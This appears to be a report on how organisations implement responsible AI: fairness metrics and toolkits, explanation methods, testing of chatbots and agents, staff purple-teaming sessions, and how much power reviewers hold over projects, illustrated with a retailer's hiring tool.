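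Monitoring was also a challenge for seven interviewees. The head of recruitment is supposed to report each month on scores, hires and complaints. In the fourth month, after the committee has extended the trial, the vendor replaces the underlying model and average scores rise by eight points. Some shops have got into the habit of interviewing everyone who scores above 70, so they suddenly have far more people to interview. Others interview only the top five and notice nothing, although the new model may be ranking people quite differently. The change should send the tool back for review, but this will happen only if the vendor's notice reaches someone who understands what it means.

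Often a use of AI has no named owner. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The Three Obstacles Slowing Responsible AI* describes companies that publish principles without defining who must apply them in daily work. Deng and colleagues found that recording problems after launch has become more common since 2023, but it is often unclear who owns the documents, and teams struggle to keep them current when models change quickly. Naming an owner on the register takes little effort and helps with both problems, as long as someone updates the name when the owner leaves.

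### How many companies take these steps

No survey in this literature follows all eight steps, but several cover parts of them. In the Network Readiness Index's *Translating AI Principles Into Industry Practice* (2023), Jacques Bughin, a former McKinsey director, summarised one such survey of more than 1,500 large companies in ten countries. About 80% had started on some form of trustworthy AI, but the average company had adopted only four of ten practices, and 2% had adopted all ten. High-tech companies were not ahead of companies in other sectors, so companies outside high tech may be less far behind than the attention given to technology firms suggests.

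Bughin's paper *Doing versus saying* (2024) reports that only a small share of large firms applied responsible AI practices extensively. Social pressure led firms more to design measures than to carry them out, while competitive pressure led them more to carry measures out. On that evidence, a retailer that mainly fears criticism might write a good policy but do little to implement it.

Reuel and colleagues surveyed senior executives at 1,000 organisations in February and March 2024. Of these, 45.5% had an AI ethics board or an equivalent, and 51.8% had a responsible AI team drawn from several disciplines. The researchers gave each organisation one score for organisational measures, such as risk management and procurement, and another for safeguards on its AI systems, such as testing performance across demographic groups. On organisational measures, 9% reached the top level, and on safeguards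 0.8% did. None reached it on both.

The researchers interpret this as a gap between planning and execution, but the two scores are not directly comparable. A safeguard earned points only if the organisation required it for all relevant systems. One that was still being rolled out earned none, whereas unfinished organisational measures earned partial credit. The survey also asked about safeguards only for risks that the executive had selected as relevant, so a company could overlook discrimination in its hiring tool without losing a point. Only 29% of executives selected discrimination.

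Other features of the survey probably make companies look better than they are. Executives described their own organisations, and the sample excluded companies with less than about $500 million in revenue and those that neither saw a risk from AI nor expected regulation. Four of the seven authors work at Accenture, a consultancy. Still, public disclosures show a similar gap, which suggests that setting up a committee is considerably easier than changing how staff use a tool. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO found that 40% of companies reported oversight of AI by the board or a committee, but only 12.4% reported a policy to ensure that a human oversees AI systems.

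### When project staff dismiss the process

Even a well-designed review depends on the people who fill in the forms. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, the observational study of one technology organisation, shows how badly a review can go as a result. Its researchers spent about 22 hours in meetings and working sessions there between April and November 2023.

The governance team had done most of what guides recommend. It supplied templates with step-by-step instructions, ran training, coached project staff one-on-one, followed up on their progress and brought in outside help, including the researchers. Project staff mostly ignored all this. One data scientist completed only the part of a design template about data sources, which she needed for her current task, and skipped the sections on fairness and validation. Another team filled in its templates after finishing the work, to show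 clients that it had complied. Responsible AI came up once, in passing, in the project meetings that governance staff attended. When the researchers asked a data scientist about possible concerns, the data scientist immediately answered that "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project".

The researchers suspect that news coverage led staff to think of responsible AI as a matter of race and gender, so projects that involved neither seemed exempt. Client deadlines are a simpler explanation, and the observations fit both. The researchers could not record the meetings, so they had to rely on notes.

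To remedy this, they showed people short fictional stories in which those people's own systems caused harm. Drawing on *Made to Stick*, a book about why some ideas are memorable, they wanted "sticky stories" that were surprising, concrete, severe, relevant and diverse. In one, an AI system that schedules lift repairs keeps postponing maintenance on the accessible lift because hardly anyone uses it. The one employee who needs the lift is trapped for hours.

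A program built on the language model GPT-4o writes the stories from a description of the user's project. It combines types of harm with people the project team might not think of, discards typical plots, and picks the most severe results. Raters (mostly the language model itself) judged 78% of the sticky stories surprising, compared with 35% of stories written from a single simple prompt. They judged slightly fewer of the sticky stories relevant, 89% against 98%, because some were overly dramatic.

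The researchers then tested the stories on 29 practitioners, most of whom were not already advocates of responsible AI. Each participant used part of Microsoft's impact assessment template to look for possible harms in a project of their own. They did this first without stories, then again for a different fairness goal with either ordinary or sticky stories.

| Average per participant | Ordinary stories | Sticky stories |
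| --- | --- | --- |
| Minutes on first task, without stories | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes on second task, with stories | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Harms listed in first task | 1.46 | 1.31 |
| Harms listed in second task | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| New categories of harm in second task | 0.31 | 1.38 |

One participant said at first that the societal harms in his field were very low, and he spent two minutes on the first task without listing any. After reading the sticky stories, he called them implausible, but then conceded that his coding tool could be biased against code written in languages other than English. Participants who read ordinary stories often skimmed them, and one asked whether he could copy a story into the form.

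Participants always did the task without stories first, so practice or fatigue could have affected the second task. This cannot easily explain the difference between the two groups, because both saw their stories second. The measures are a larger problem, because time on the task includes time spent reading, and participants could ask for extra stories. The program is also designed to cover several types of harm, so some of the new categories may have come straight from the stories. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that sticky stories hold people's attention for an hour, but weaker evidence that people become better at finding harms on their own.

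There is little evidence of lasting change. Two months later the researchers wrote to 25 participants, and nine replied. The six who had read sticky stories described changes such as stricter data labelling or more safety checks, while the three who had read ordinary stories reported almost no changes. People who had acted on the session were probably more likely to answer, and nobody checked the replies. The researchers recruited the participants online rather than trying the stories on the dismissive staff at the original organisation.

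At the retailer, the person to convince would be the head of recruitment, who is not a data scientist and did not build the tool. The story might be about an experienced shop assistant whom the tool ranks 84th out of 90 because of a six-year gap in her CV, when she was caring for a parent. Putting such a story at the top of the impact assessment would take almost no effort. The experiment tested only a single session, so these stories might work less well by the tenth assessment of the year.

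## How systems are tested and documented

Before the retailer's committee met, its data analyst asked to try the hiring tool on past applications. Because the retailer rents the tool, she can only submit applications and see the scores, and the vendor may limit even that. A company with its own model can do more with most of the usual testing tools.

| Tool | What it does | With the company's own model | With a rented model |
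| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fairness toolkit | Compares results between groups | Measure gaps, then retrain or adjust the model | Measure gaps, and perhaps move the pass mark |
| Explanation method | Estimates how much each input affected a result | Run it freely | Run it if the vendor allows many queries and returns scores |
| Model documentation | Records purpose, data, tests and limits | Write it | Read the vendor's, and record the company's own use |
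| Checklist | Reminds staff of questions to ask | Cover everything from data collection onwards | Cover purchase, settings and use |
| Adversarial testing | People try to make the system fail | Repair the model or the software around it | Change instructions, filters or documents, and report faults to the vendor |
| Governance software | Stores the register, assessments and approvals | Attach full test records | Attach whatever the vendor discloses |

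### Fairness toolkits

Fairlearn and AIF360 are free code libraries for measuring and reducing unfairness. Fairlearn came from Microsoft and is now maintained by a community of developers, while AIF360 is IBM's. In *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) counted more than 71 fairness metrics and nine methods for reducing bias in AIF360.

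A fairness metric is a number comparing how a system treats different groups. To calculate one, the analyst needs a table with a row for each applicant, showing the tool's decision and the applicant's group. Some metrics also require data on whether each applicant was actually qualified. The toolkit does not need access to the model's internals, so a company can use it equally well on a system it rents. The table may be harder to get, because many companies do not record applicants' ethnicity or disability, and the law may restrict them from collecting this data.

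Reducing a gap usually takes more access. A company can rebalance the data before training, change how the model learns, or adjust the decisions afterwards. A company that rents its model can normally only adjust the decisions, for example by giving each group its own pass mark. *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues, 2023) points out that this can itself be direct discrimination. IBM advises using AIF360 only where a system allocates something or assesses risk, and where the protected groups are well defined. That includes hiring tools but not customer service chatbots.

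### SHAP and LIME

SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, divides a prediction among the inputs that produced it. It uses a method from game theory for sharing a team's winnings according to what each player contributes.

Suppose the hiring tool uses only two inputs, work experience and written answers. It gives a typical applicant 50 points and a particular applicant 76. With her real experience but typical answers, she would score 62. With her real answers but typical experience, she would score 58. Her experience adds 12 points if it is added first (50 to 62) and 18 if it is added second (58 to 76), and SHAP assigns it the average, 15. Her answers add 8 or 14, so they get 11. The two averages add up to the 26-point difference between her and the typical applicant. A real model has many more inputs and far more possible orders, so the software has to use approximations or shortcuts.

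LIME makes many slightly altered copies of one application, records how the model's score changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. The formula describes the model only for similar applications. Analysts can combine SHAP values from many predictions to describe the whole model.

Both methods can work without access to the model's internals, but they need to query the model many times. They also explain only the model's score. If SHAP attributes 15 points of a score to experience, that does not show that experience makes someone better at selling clothes.

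A company that builds its own model can instead choose one that people can read directly. A generalized additive model (GAM) adds up a separate curve for each input, so an analyst can plot exactly how age or experience changes the score. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) states that GAMs can be as accurate as some much more complex models.

### Documents, checklists and governance software

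A model card describes a model's purpose, performance and limits, and a datasheet describes where a dataset came from and whom it covers. Some providers also publish system cards, which cover a model's abilities, tests and known faults. None of these can describe what happens at the retailer, so the retailer should keep its own record that the vendor's accuracy figure comes from office jobs, that shop managers mostly read the top ten names, and which version of the model was running each month.

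Checklists often have the opposite problem of being too general. In *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, Madaio, Chen and colleagues studied how practitioners adapt a fairness checklist written to suit many kinds of AI. At the retailer, an item about "affected groups" might become a question about whether anyone has tested answers from people who write English as a second language. Making that change takes some knowledge of the job and the applicants, so a good checklist is not enough by itself.

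Governance software from companies such as Credo AI and OneTrust keeps the register, sends forms to reviewers and stores a dated record of what they approved. It is useful once a company has more than a few dozen systems to track. It does not make the systems fairer, and a register can show a green tick beside a poorly designed test. Most claims about the software's benefits come from the companies that sell it.

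### Two measures that disagree

Suppose 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B go through the hiring tool's first screen, and 60 from A and 42 from B pass. Dividing 42% by 60% gives a selection ratio of 0.70. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from 1978 American hiring guidelines, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign of discrimination, so the tool fails this test.

Now suppose that 60 applicants from A and 40 from B are qualified. The tool passes 90% of the qualified applicants in each group, 54 from A and 36 from B. It therefore meets a standard called equal opportunity, under which qualified people should have the same chance of passing whichever group they belong to. The results differ again under two other common measures.

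| Measure | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of all applicants who pass | 60% | 42% |
| Share of qualified applicants who pass | 90% | 90% |
| Share of unqualified applicants who pass | 15% | 10% |
| Share of those passing who are qualified | 90% | 86% |

The measures disagree because the groups contain different shares of qualified people. If *q* is the share of a group that is qualified, *t* the pass rate of its qualified members and *f* the pass rate of the rest, then:

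pass rate = *q* × *t* + (1 − *q*) × *f*

For A this is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.60, and for B it is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.42. If *t* and *f* are the same for both groups but *q* is not, the overall pass rates can match only when *t* equals *f*. The tool would then be useless, because it would pass unqualified people as readily as qualified ones. Even a perfect tool, which passed every qualified applicant and nobody else, would pass 60 from A and 40 from B. Its ratio would be 0.67, worse than the flawed tool's 0.70.

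The retailer could reach a ratio of 0.80 by passing six more people from B. Only four of the people it rejected from B are qualified, so at least two of the six would be unqualified. If the six included all four qualified people, every qualified applicant from B would pass, compared with 90% from A, and equal opportunity would no longer hold. If the six included none of them, equal opportunity would still hold, but the tool would pass 20% of unqualified applicants from B, compared with 15% from A.

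Fairlearn can calculate all these numbers in seconds, but the retailer has to choose which one to act on. That choice depends largely on what "qualified" means. If it means that an applicant can do the job, there is a good case for equal opportunity. If it means that past managers rated similar people highly, and those managers favoured group A, then equal opportunity mostly measures how closely the tool reproduces their ratings. The selection ratio avoids this problem because it leaves out qualifications, which is also its main weakness.

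In practice the retailer may not have the choice, because it never learns how rejected applicants would have done in the job. It can always calculate the selection ratio, but to measure equal opportunity it needs an independent judgement of some of the applicants it rejected. The committee's condition that recruiters read 200 low-scoring applications without seeing the scores would partly meet this need. Sample size also matters. A gap of 60 to 42 between two groups of 100 applicants is unlikely to be due to chance, but a gap of 12 to 8 between two groups of 20 could easily be.

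### Early studies of misuse

In three studies between 2020 and 2023, researchers watched or questioned practitioners who were using these tools on set tasks. All three studies found people trusting the tools more than they should.

Kaur and colleagues (2020) first interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work. They then gave 11 others, all at one large technology company, a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000. The data came from the 1994 US census, and the researchers had planted faults in it. For example, they changed the recorded age to 38 for a tenth of the high earners, so the model predicted unusually high incomes at that age. Six participants had charts from a GAM and five had charts from SHAP.

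Four of the 11 participants noticed the problem with age. One who missed it wrote of the spike at 38, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". Only one participant noticed that three labels for federal employees meant the same thing. Participants caught the four faults planted in the data 11 times out of a possible 44, even though any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as a catch. They still rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average. Some trusted the tools because they were popular and free to download.

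Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. Some saw charts with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared most important. These participants had less confidence in the model but were about as willing to deploy it as those who saw the correct charts. Across all groups, about two thirds rated the model as ready to deploy. Participants had nothing at stake and could not explore the data themselves, so the survey may overstate how readily they would deploy such a model at work. They also read the GAM charts more accurately than the SHAP ones, which suggests that the choice of tool matters.

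The 2022 study by Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues better reflects ordinary companies, because its 11 participants included data staff from retail, financial services, and oil and gas. All had faced fairness problems at work, but none had used a fairness toolkit before. They thought aloud while trying two toolkits, Fairlearn and AIF360, on the task of predicting which Portuguese secondary school students needed tutoring.

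Nine participants assumed that sex was a sensitive attribute, and seven of those tried to make the model fair by deleting or ignoring such attributes. This often fails because other data can stand in for the deleted attributes. For example, a hiring tool may have no record of an applicant's sex but still have a record of a six-year career gap for raising children. None of the seven considered such proxies. Deleting the attribute everywhere also makes it impossible to check the results. A company may have good legal reasons to keep sex out of the model, but it can hold the information separately for testing.

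The toolkits also influenced how participants defined the problem. Seven had planned to predict a grade or another number, and five of them switched to a yes-or-no prediction because the toolkits handled that better. A bank that did the same might test its loan approvals for fairness but ignore the interest rates it charges. Time pressure probably encourages such shortcuts. In the accompanying survey, 14 of the 24 people who answered the question said they would look for the fastest solution to a fairness problem.

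Between April and June 2022, Balayn and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners, 20 of whom already knew the fairness toolkits Fairlearn or AIF360. All 30 did a task on predicting hospital readmissions. The ten newcomers then had a tutorial on one toolkit and did a second healthcare task. Before the tutorial, they did not naturally think about fairness, but afterwards they discussed which groups the model might harm and how to correct it.

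But 12 of the 30 ran every metric in the toolkits without considering what it meant, and often declared the model fair once some arbitrarily chosen figures looked acceptable. The 12 included six of the ten newcomers to fairness work, four of the nine people with moderate experience and two of the 11 with the most. With dozens of metrics available, almost any model will look fair on some of them, as the hiring tool does on equal opportunity.

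How people had learned also seemed to matter. All ten participants who had learned through contact with researchers or mixed teams chose metrics to suit the case. Half of those who had learned mainly from code looked at every metric without considering what it meant. The groups are small, and people who seek out such contact may have been more careful to begin with. Still, a bank with a lawyer, a lending specialist and an analyst in the same building could easily have them choose the metric together.

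### Uptake and skill since 2023

The people in these experiments were mostly new to the tools, and many more practitioners use them now. The review of 161 studies by Deng and colleagues found that few practitioners knew the toolkits before 2022, whereas later studies describe people using them to audit products. Practitioners have also started to adapt SHAP and LIME to give particular audiences the explanations they need. Some organisations now have set procedures for testing fairness, and use of model cards has grown. *From Expectation to Habit* (2024) found that habit was one reason software practitioners used fairness toolkits, so making the test a routine step may achieve more than giving further talks on why fairness matters.

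Practitioners' skills have improved less. In interviews as recent as 2025, some practitioners wanted to use toolkits but could not tell disparate impact, which the selection ratio measures, from equal opportunity. Studies from 2023 to 2025 again found that people trust explanations they do not understand. Balayn's *Harmful Impacts of ML* found no common standard in what developers worried about or what they did about it.

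The tools are part of the problem. *From Literature to Practice* (2024) assessed fairness testing tools for industry and found that many were hard to use and lacked detailed instructions. In *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (2025), practitioners who reviewed six well-known fairness tools found them slow to learn. A compliance officer at an insurer is even less likely to know what a metric measures, and needs an analyst to explain it.

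### What counts as a fair answer

Fairness is harder to measure in a chatbot built on a large language model than in a hiring screen. A hiring screen passes or rejects each applicant, so an analyst can count the results. A chatbot can give countless different answers, and may answer the same question differently the next day. It is often unclear which groups an answer affects, and even checking whether two answers mean the same thing is hard to automate. The review by Deng and colleagues reports that practitioners struggle to define "fair output" for such systems, let alone measure it.

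A company can avoid part of the problem by testing something narrower. The retailer might take 200 customer questions about refunds and write each one twice, once in fluent English and once as someone learning English might write it. Staff would then mark whether each answer states the policy correctly. If the chatbot gets 190 of the fluent questions right and 165 of the others, the company has measured a gap that it can try to close. But the test covers only refunds and only the difference that someone thought to look for, so it would miss a chatbot that gives everyone the right policy but is ruder to some customers.

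### How companies test language models

For *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people between February and May 2025, most of whom built products on language models that other companies had trained. Their products included shopping assistants, clinical notes, voice controls for cars and services for local government. Several worked for small technology firms, so the sample does not represent ordinary companies, but it is closer to them than samples of people who train models.

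Twelve of the 19 participants described starting with a "vibe check", trying the system and judging whether the answers seem right. This can be careful work. One designer ran the same prompts for different fictional characters, read the answers aloud and gave each a mark in a large spreadsheet. Another participant used early impressions to decide what to test, then generated many answers under different settings for users to rate.

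Seventeen collected feedback from users, often as thumbs up or down. These ratings were of little use for legal research, because a thumbs down does not show whether the system cited the wrong case or misread the right one. Watching people use the product revealed more. In one session, a user was delighted when the system did something only loosely related to the request, which the developers considered a bug.

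Fifteen relied on experts, such as lawyers who checked legal answers or interior designers who scored a retail product's suggestions for accuracy. Thirteen used some automated tests, but nobody ran a full set of standard benchmarks on their product. One participant called such benchmarks "bordering on useless". Three used another language model as a judge, for instance to check that an answer matched the documents the system had looked up. This costs little, but the model can be wrong, so someone needs to compare a sample of its ratings with an expert's.

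Even with good test results, a company may not know what to fix. Suppose the retailer's chatbot tells a customer that she has 30 days more to return a coat than the 30 she actually has. The policy document may be out of date, the search may have fetched the wrong page, the instructions may be unclear, or the model may have ignored a correct page. Van der Maden and colleagues call this the results-actionability gap. The retailer can narrow it by testing one part at a time. If the chatbot answers correctly when staff paste in the right page, the search or the stored document is probably at fault, and the retailer can repair either without changing the model. One participant linked every test to a written requirement, so a failure immediately showed which requirement the product had missed.

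### Measuring agents in production

An AI agent uses tools or other software to carry out tasks with several steps, so a tester has to consider what it does as well as what it writes. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest account of how companies handle this. It draws on 20 case studies and a survey of 306 people who build agents, both conducted between April and November 2025, and focuses on 86 agents that were already in use or in a pilot. Finance was one of the most common fields, and four of the authors work at the bank Intesa Sanpaolo.

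In the study, 74% of teams rely on people to check agents' work, 52% use a model as a judge, and 42% use fixed rules. Only 31 people answered that question, so 74% is about 23 people, but the case studies support this finding. Fifteen of the 20 teams in the case studies had no benchmark (a set of tasks with known correct results) and relied on methods such as user feedback and comparing two versions of the agent on real work. Every team that used a model as a judge also had people review the output.

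In two of the cases, the judge rated its confidence in each answer. Experts read those with low ratings and a random sample of the rest. Without the random sample, nobody would find the mistakes in the answers with high ratings. Suppose an insurer's agent handles 1,000 requests and the judge sends 200 to experts. If the experts also read 40 of the other 800 and find two errors, about 40 of the 800 are probably wrong. Because the sample is so small, the true number could be anywhere from about five to more than 130, so the insurer should have more of the 800 read before relying on the agent.

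One agent prepared requests for insurers to approve medical treatment. It looked up the patient's coverage, reviewed whether the treatment was medically necessary and identified risks, always in that order. Its developers learned of some mistakes only later, through financial losses or delays for patients. Software developers can find an agent's mistakes much sooner by running the code it writes. A hospital or insurer usually has to pay an expert to read the output, and teams in regulated fields needed months to collect and label test cases.

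Teams also made up for weak testing by limiting what agents could do. Of the 60 people who said how many steps their agent took before a person intervened, 68% said ten or fewer. Some agents could read a system but not change it, and others could only recommend an action for an employee to approve. Teams may have loosened these limits since 2025 as agents have become more capable. Requiring approval also helps only if employees read the recommendations, and an employee who approves 300 a day may soon stop reading them.

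Renting the model causes a further problem, because a newer model could break an agent that had worked well. Fourteen of the 20 teams used models without extra training, and 17 used closed models that only the provider could change. One team kept old models running beside the new ones to guard against such failures. Several teams built up sets of questions with agreed answers and added to them as users found new problems. A company that reruns such a set after every update can discover a change like the eight-point rise in scores in the retailer's hiring tool before its shop managers do.

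Responsible AI was not these developers' main concern. As their top priority, 38% chose technical performance, including reliability, while 17% chose compliance and 3% governance. The sample came largely from the researchers' own networks and from events for people who build agents, so compliance staff at the same companies might well have answered differently. Someone should still check whether the tests cover discrimination and privacy as well as task completion, especially since 69% of the agents retrieved confidential data.

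### Open testing by staff at TELUS

TELUS, a Canadian communications company, invites employees from any department to help break its AI systems. In security testing, a "red team" usually attacks a system and a "blue team" defends it. TELUS combines the two in what it calls purple teaming. TELUS's *Building responsible AI together* (2025) describes sessions where developers, privacy experts and security specialists join staff who have no technical background.

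Participants first receive training on how AI works and what can go wrong. They might then write to a chatbot in regional slang, try to draw it off topic or pretend to be a distressed customer. The group discusses each unexpected answer, and the developers use what they learn to fix the chatbot. The testing requires only access to the chatbot, so it works as well on another company's model as on one built in-house. TELUS would usually fix a fault by changing the chatbot's instructions, its filters or the documents it retrieves.

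In OneTrust's *Why Everyone Should Help Break Your AI* (2026), Pam Snively, chief data and trust officer at TELUS, describes persuading sceptics at the company to use purple teaming to test its first generative AI support tool for customers. Purple teaming is not compulsory for every system. In its submission to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, TELUS says that it "may" use the method where its internal assessment, the Data Enablement Plan, identifies a need.

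TELUS has won awards for the programme, but it does not report how many faults the sessions found, how serious they were or how many it fixed. It also has a commercial interest in promoting the programme, because it markets its own AI platform, Fuel iX. Fuel iX's *How to Bake Responsible AI Into Generative AI Deployments* (2024) presents purple teaming as part of what makes the product responsible. Having its own platform makes TELUS less typical of companies that only buy AI, although a retailer could copy the sessions without TELUS's engineers.

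A company that offers its employees several AI models should test each one separately, because a weakness in one may not appear in another. TELUS employees, for example, can choose among several models through Fuel iX, according to Google Cloud. Employees who test a system know the company's products and jargon, so they may not ask the questions that confuse customers. Armilla AI, an outside evaluator, says it tested TELUS's customer service application in two languages. A retailer with a smaller budget could invite a dozen customers to a test session, including some who shop in a second language or use a screen reader.

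## What power practitioners have to change or stop a project

The retailer's committee could have refused the hiring tool, but it approved a trial with conditions. Many responsible AI practitioners do not have that choice. They may hold any of four powers, and a title such as "head of responsible AI" does not show which.

| Power | Example at the retailer | How a determined manager gets round it |
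| --- | --- | --- |
| To advise | The governance lead warns that the ranking will in effect reject most applicants | Reads the warning and goes ahead |
| To attach conditions | The committee demands that the vendor remove the time limit | Signs the contract without that term, or never checks |
| To delay | The lead holds the request until the vendor supplies test results | Asks a senior executive for an exemption |
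| To refuse | The committee turns the tool down | Appeals to the chief executive, or buys something similar without asking |

The powers to advise, set conditions, delay and refuse overlap in practice. A condition that the vendor cannot meet amounts to a refusal, and so does a delay that outlasts the budget year. A refusal that an executive can easily reverse is closer to advice. A reviewer's power therefore depends as much on who can overrule them as on what the policy allows them to do. In the interview studies, practitioners nearly always advise, often negotiate conditions and sometimes win a delay, but they seldom decide whether a project goes ahead.

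### Measuring a problem and getting it fixed

*Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) is the most detailed study of how much influence practitioners' advice has. Between February and July 2023, the researchers interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies in the United States. Most were engineers, product managers or researchers, and 18 worked at companies with at least 80,000 employees. The study deliberately excluded legal and policy staff, who would do much of this work at a bank or retailer.

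The interviewees could explain in detail how they found and measured problems, but many knew much less about what product teams then decided. This makes sense because measuring a problem takes a product team almost no work, while fixing it may mean dropping a feature or losing a month. One ethics team got a fairness metric built into the system its company used to compare versions of a product. An interviewee said that getting people to act on the metric was a separate problem.

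Formal procedures helped, but only to a limited extent. One applied scientist worked at a company with well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, but was told "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think" when joining a major product three months before its launch.

Practitioners at companies with established procedures had some power to impose conditions on projects. They read the product team's documents and decided which changes the team had to make before launch and which could wait for later releases. But product teams could bargain over these changes. Before the release of one generative AI product, the ethics team wanted to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs. The product team refused because it considered allowing them a selling point, but it accepted the cautious recommendations for other parts of the system.

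Postponing a fix to a later release is similarly risky because product teams under pressure tend to choose a quick patch, and reviewers have less leverage once the product is out. One company rushed out a list of blocked words before a public demonstration, and the list broke other systems.

Product teams also controlled what reviewers could find out. Some kept their release dates secret. One ethics team could not get a test connection that behaved like the customer version, so it had to write its own programs to collect the product's outputs. A company that buys AI may face the same problem with its vendor, and its reviewers have even less chance to ask the developers in person.

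Ethics staff gained power during crises, such as when the news had reported a fault or an election was near. They could then insist on changes that product teams would normally resist, and some of those changes lasted. One engineer's method for distinguishing kinds of sensitive content at high-risk times grew into a broader project. This power is unreliable, because someone may already have suffered the harm by the time the company listens.

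Some interviewees did not want more authority. Many saw their job as supplying good analysis, and one thought product managers should decide because a model also has to be useful and affordable. This argument is fair if the manager weighs the harm properly. It is weaker when the harm falls on people the manager never meets, such as rejected job applicants, while the benefits improve the manager's own results.

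### When nobody answers for the decision

Advice is easiest to ignore when no one has to account for ignoring it. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (*Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, 2021) describe this from 26 interviews in late 2019 with people at 19 organisations, mostly in the United States. The interviewees worked in law, human resources, policy and sales as well as engineering, a broader sample than that of Ahlawat and colleagues. Fourteen worked on responsible AI alone, and 11 did it as volunteers on top of their official jobs.

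Practitioners most often described unclear roles, with no department clearly responsible for responsible AI work. A data scientist who volunteered had seen ethical concerns but struggled to get managers and the responsible AI team to discuss them, and said that "More senior people are making the decisions." Several others said colleagues listened to them because they were senior. That kind of power depends on the individual, so the company loses it when that person changes jobs.

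Incentives also discouraged teams from changing or delaying a project. Companies judged product teams on clicks, new users and revenue, usually over short periods. A manager who held back a launch to fix a fairness problem could look worse on all of these measures, and none of them captured the benefit to the public. Some organisations had begun to hold teams to their commitments, send disputes up to management and set up review boards. But Rakova and colleagues also found that new procedures did little to resolve disputes when rigid incentives still discouraged people from dealing with them.

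These interviews are seven years old, but later studies have consistently found that the work gets low priority. In more than 120 of the 161 papers that Deng and colleagues reviewed, companies often ranked responsible AI below other AI work. This count of papers doesn't show what share of companies do so, and people whose job is responsible AI may be quick to feel that other work is put ahead of theirs. Still, so many studies with different samples and methods are unlikely to all be wrong in the same way.

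Formal policies show signs of improvement. The same review describes leading firms that have written responsible AI criteria into purchasing and product development, including risk thresholds that a tool must meet before use. A threshold gives a reviewer a firmer basis for objecting than her own opinion, but it gives her power only if the company stops the purchase when a tool falls short.

### Five obstacles in Swiss organisations

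Viganò, Hauser and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping and Mitigating the Pains of Responsible Artificial Intelligence Implementation*, looked at organisations in Switzerland. They interviewed 11 people between June and September 2024, nine in jobs related to responsible AI and two academics who advise companies. They then discussed the results at a workshop with 13 participants, nine of them from six Swiss companies. They sorted what they heard into five obstacles:

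- Money: companies often have no budget for the work and expect to finish it in a few weeks. Safeguards can also reduce a project's profits.
- Structure: responsibility is scattered across legal, IT and digital responsibility staff, top managers take little part, and there is no set way to settle conflicts with business goals.
- Concepts and techniques: staff are unsure what words such as "transparency" require of them, and technical staff lack ways to measure trustworthiness.
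- Culture: companies wait to see what others do.
- Regulation: companies were unsure which rules would apply to them.

Of these obstacles, the lack of a process for settling disagreements affects practitioners' power most directly. Without one, if a sales director and a privacy lawyer disagree about a tool, the one with more influence will usually win. Vague conditions also weaken practitioners, because a reviewer can hardly enforce "the system must be transparent" if nobody can tell whether the vendor has met it. A requirement that the vendor give every rejected applicant the three main reasons for the score is much easier to enforce.

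One interviewee explained frankly how the first obstacle can defeat a formal check. Speaking hypothetically as a manager who badly wanted a project to succeed, the interviewee said, "I might consider ways to circumvent such checks."

Viganò and colleagues suggest rating each obstacle on how much control the organisation has over it and how visible it is. They warn that companies prefer to tackle visible problems because managers can show results and take credit. A habit of giving way to the sales department may do more damage than a missing job description, but it is harder to see and to fix.

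Few of the interviewees worked at ordinary companies. Most came from consultancies and other service providers, along with a university, a nonprofit and a state-owned enterprise. Consultants can describe obstacles that many companies share, but they see only companies that have asked for help. They also earn money from the kind of thorough reform the paper recommends. The study is a pilot and does not show how common each obstacle is.

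### Arguments that won support

A practitioner who cannot order a change has to give someone else a reason to make it. In *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024) asked which reasons had worked, interviewing 16 people from 13 companies between July and September 2023. Ten were scientists or engineers, two worked on products and four were managers or executives. Three worked in finance, one in health care and one in manufacturing, so the study covers ordinary companies somewhat better than the other two American studies do.

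Every interviewee mentioned fear of bad publicity. Several kept a list of other companies' failures to show to managers, and one called this the most effective argument. A practitioner with little authority can use these examples to raise a risk without accusing anyone in the room. But the same fear led staff at one social media company to avoid any visible responsible AI work, in case journalists criticised it as inadequate.

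Other arguments appealed to things the company already wanted. A bank employee said customers stop trusting a bank with a damaged brand. Someone at a manufacturer told a team eager for more data that people would share more if the system were easier to understand. Some interviewees linked the work to their company's environmental commitments or stated values, and nearly all cited the need to comply with the law. Three interviewees had the most success when they combined a number with a story about one user.

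Practitioners also made their requests easier to grant by attaching fairness work to changes already under way, such as a move to new hardware or a data cleanup. The interviewee at the manufacturer offered less compliance paperwork to teams that took responsible AI seriously, and more to those that did not. Reviewers with no formal power to delay a project can evidently still slow it down this way. "You can just kind of lean on people and annoy people with paperwork," this person said.

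One interviewee, at a social media company, got teams to postpone a launch by a fixed number of weeks, called a "time-box", and to work on responsible AI during that time. Teams agreed because they knew when the delay would end. However, a team can show effort for the whole delay without fixing anything. Ending the delay only when the product passes a test would solve this, but it would remove the certainty that made teams agree.

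Wang and colleagues looked for successes, so their study cannot show how often the same arguments failed. Two of the three authors also worked for a company in the responsible AI business. A more basic problem is that a practitioner who always argues from the company's interests has few arguments against a harmful system that is profitable, legal and unlikely to attract attention. Ahlawat and colleagues found this problem, and one product manager told them there was "virtually no way" to get fairness work done if it hurt the product and carried no legal risk in the near future.

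### What chief AI officers control

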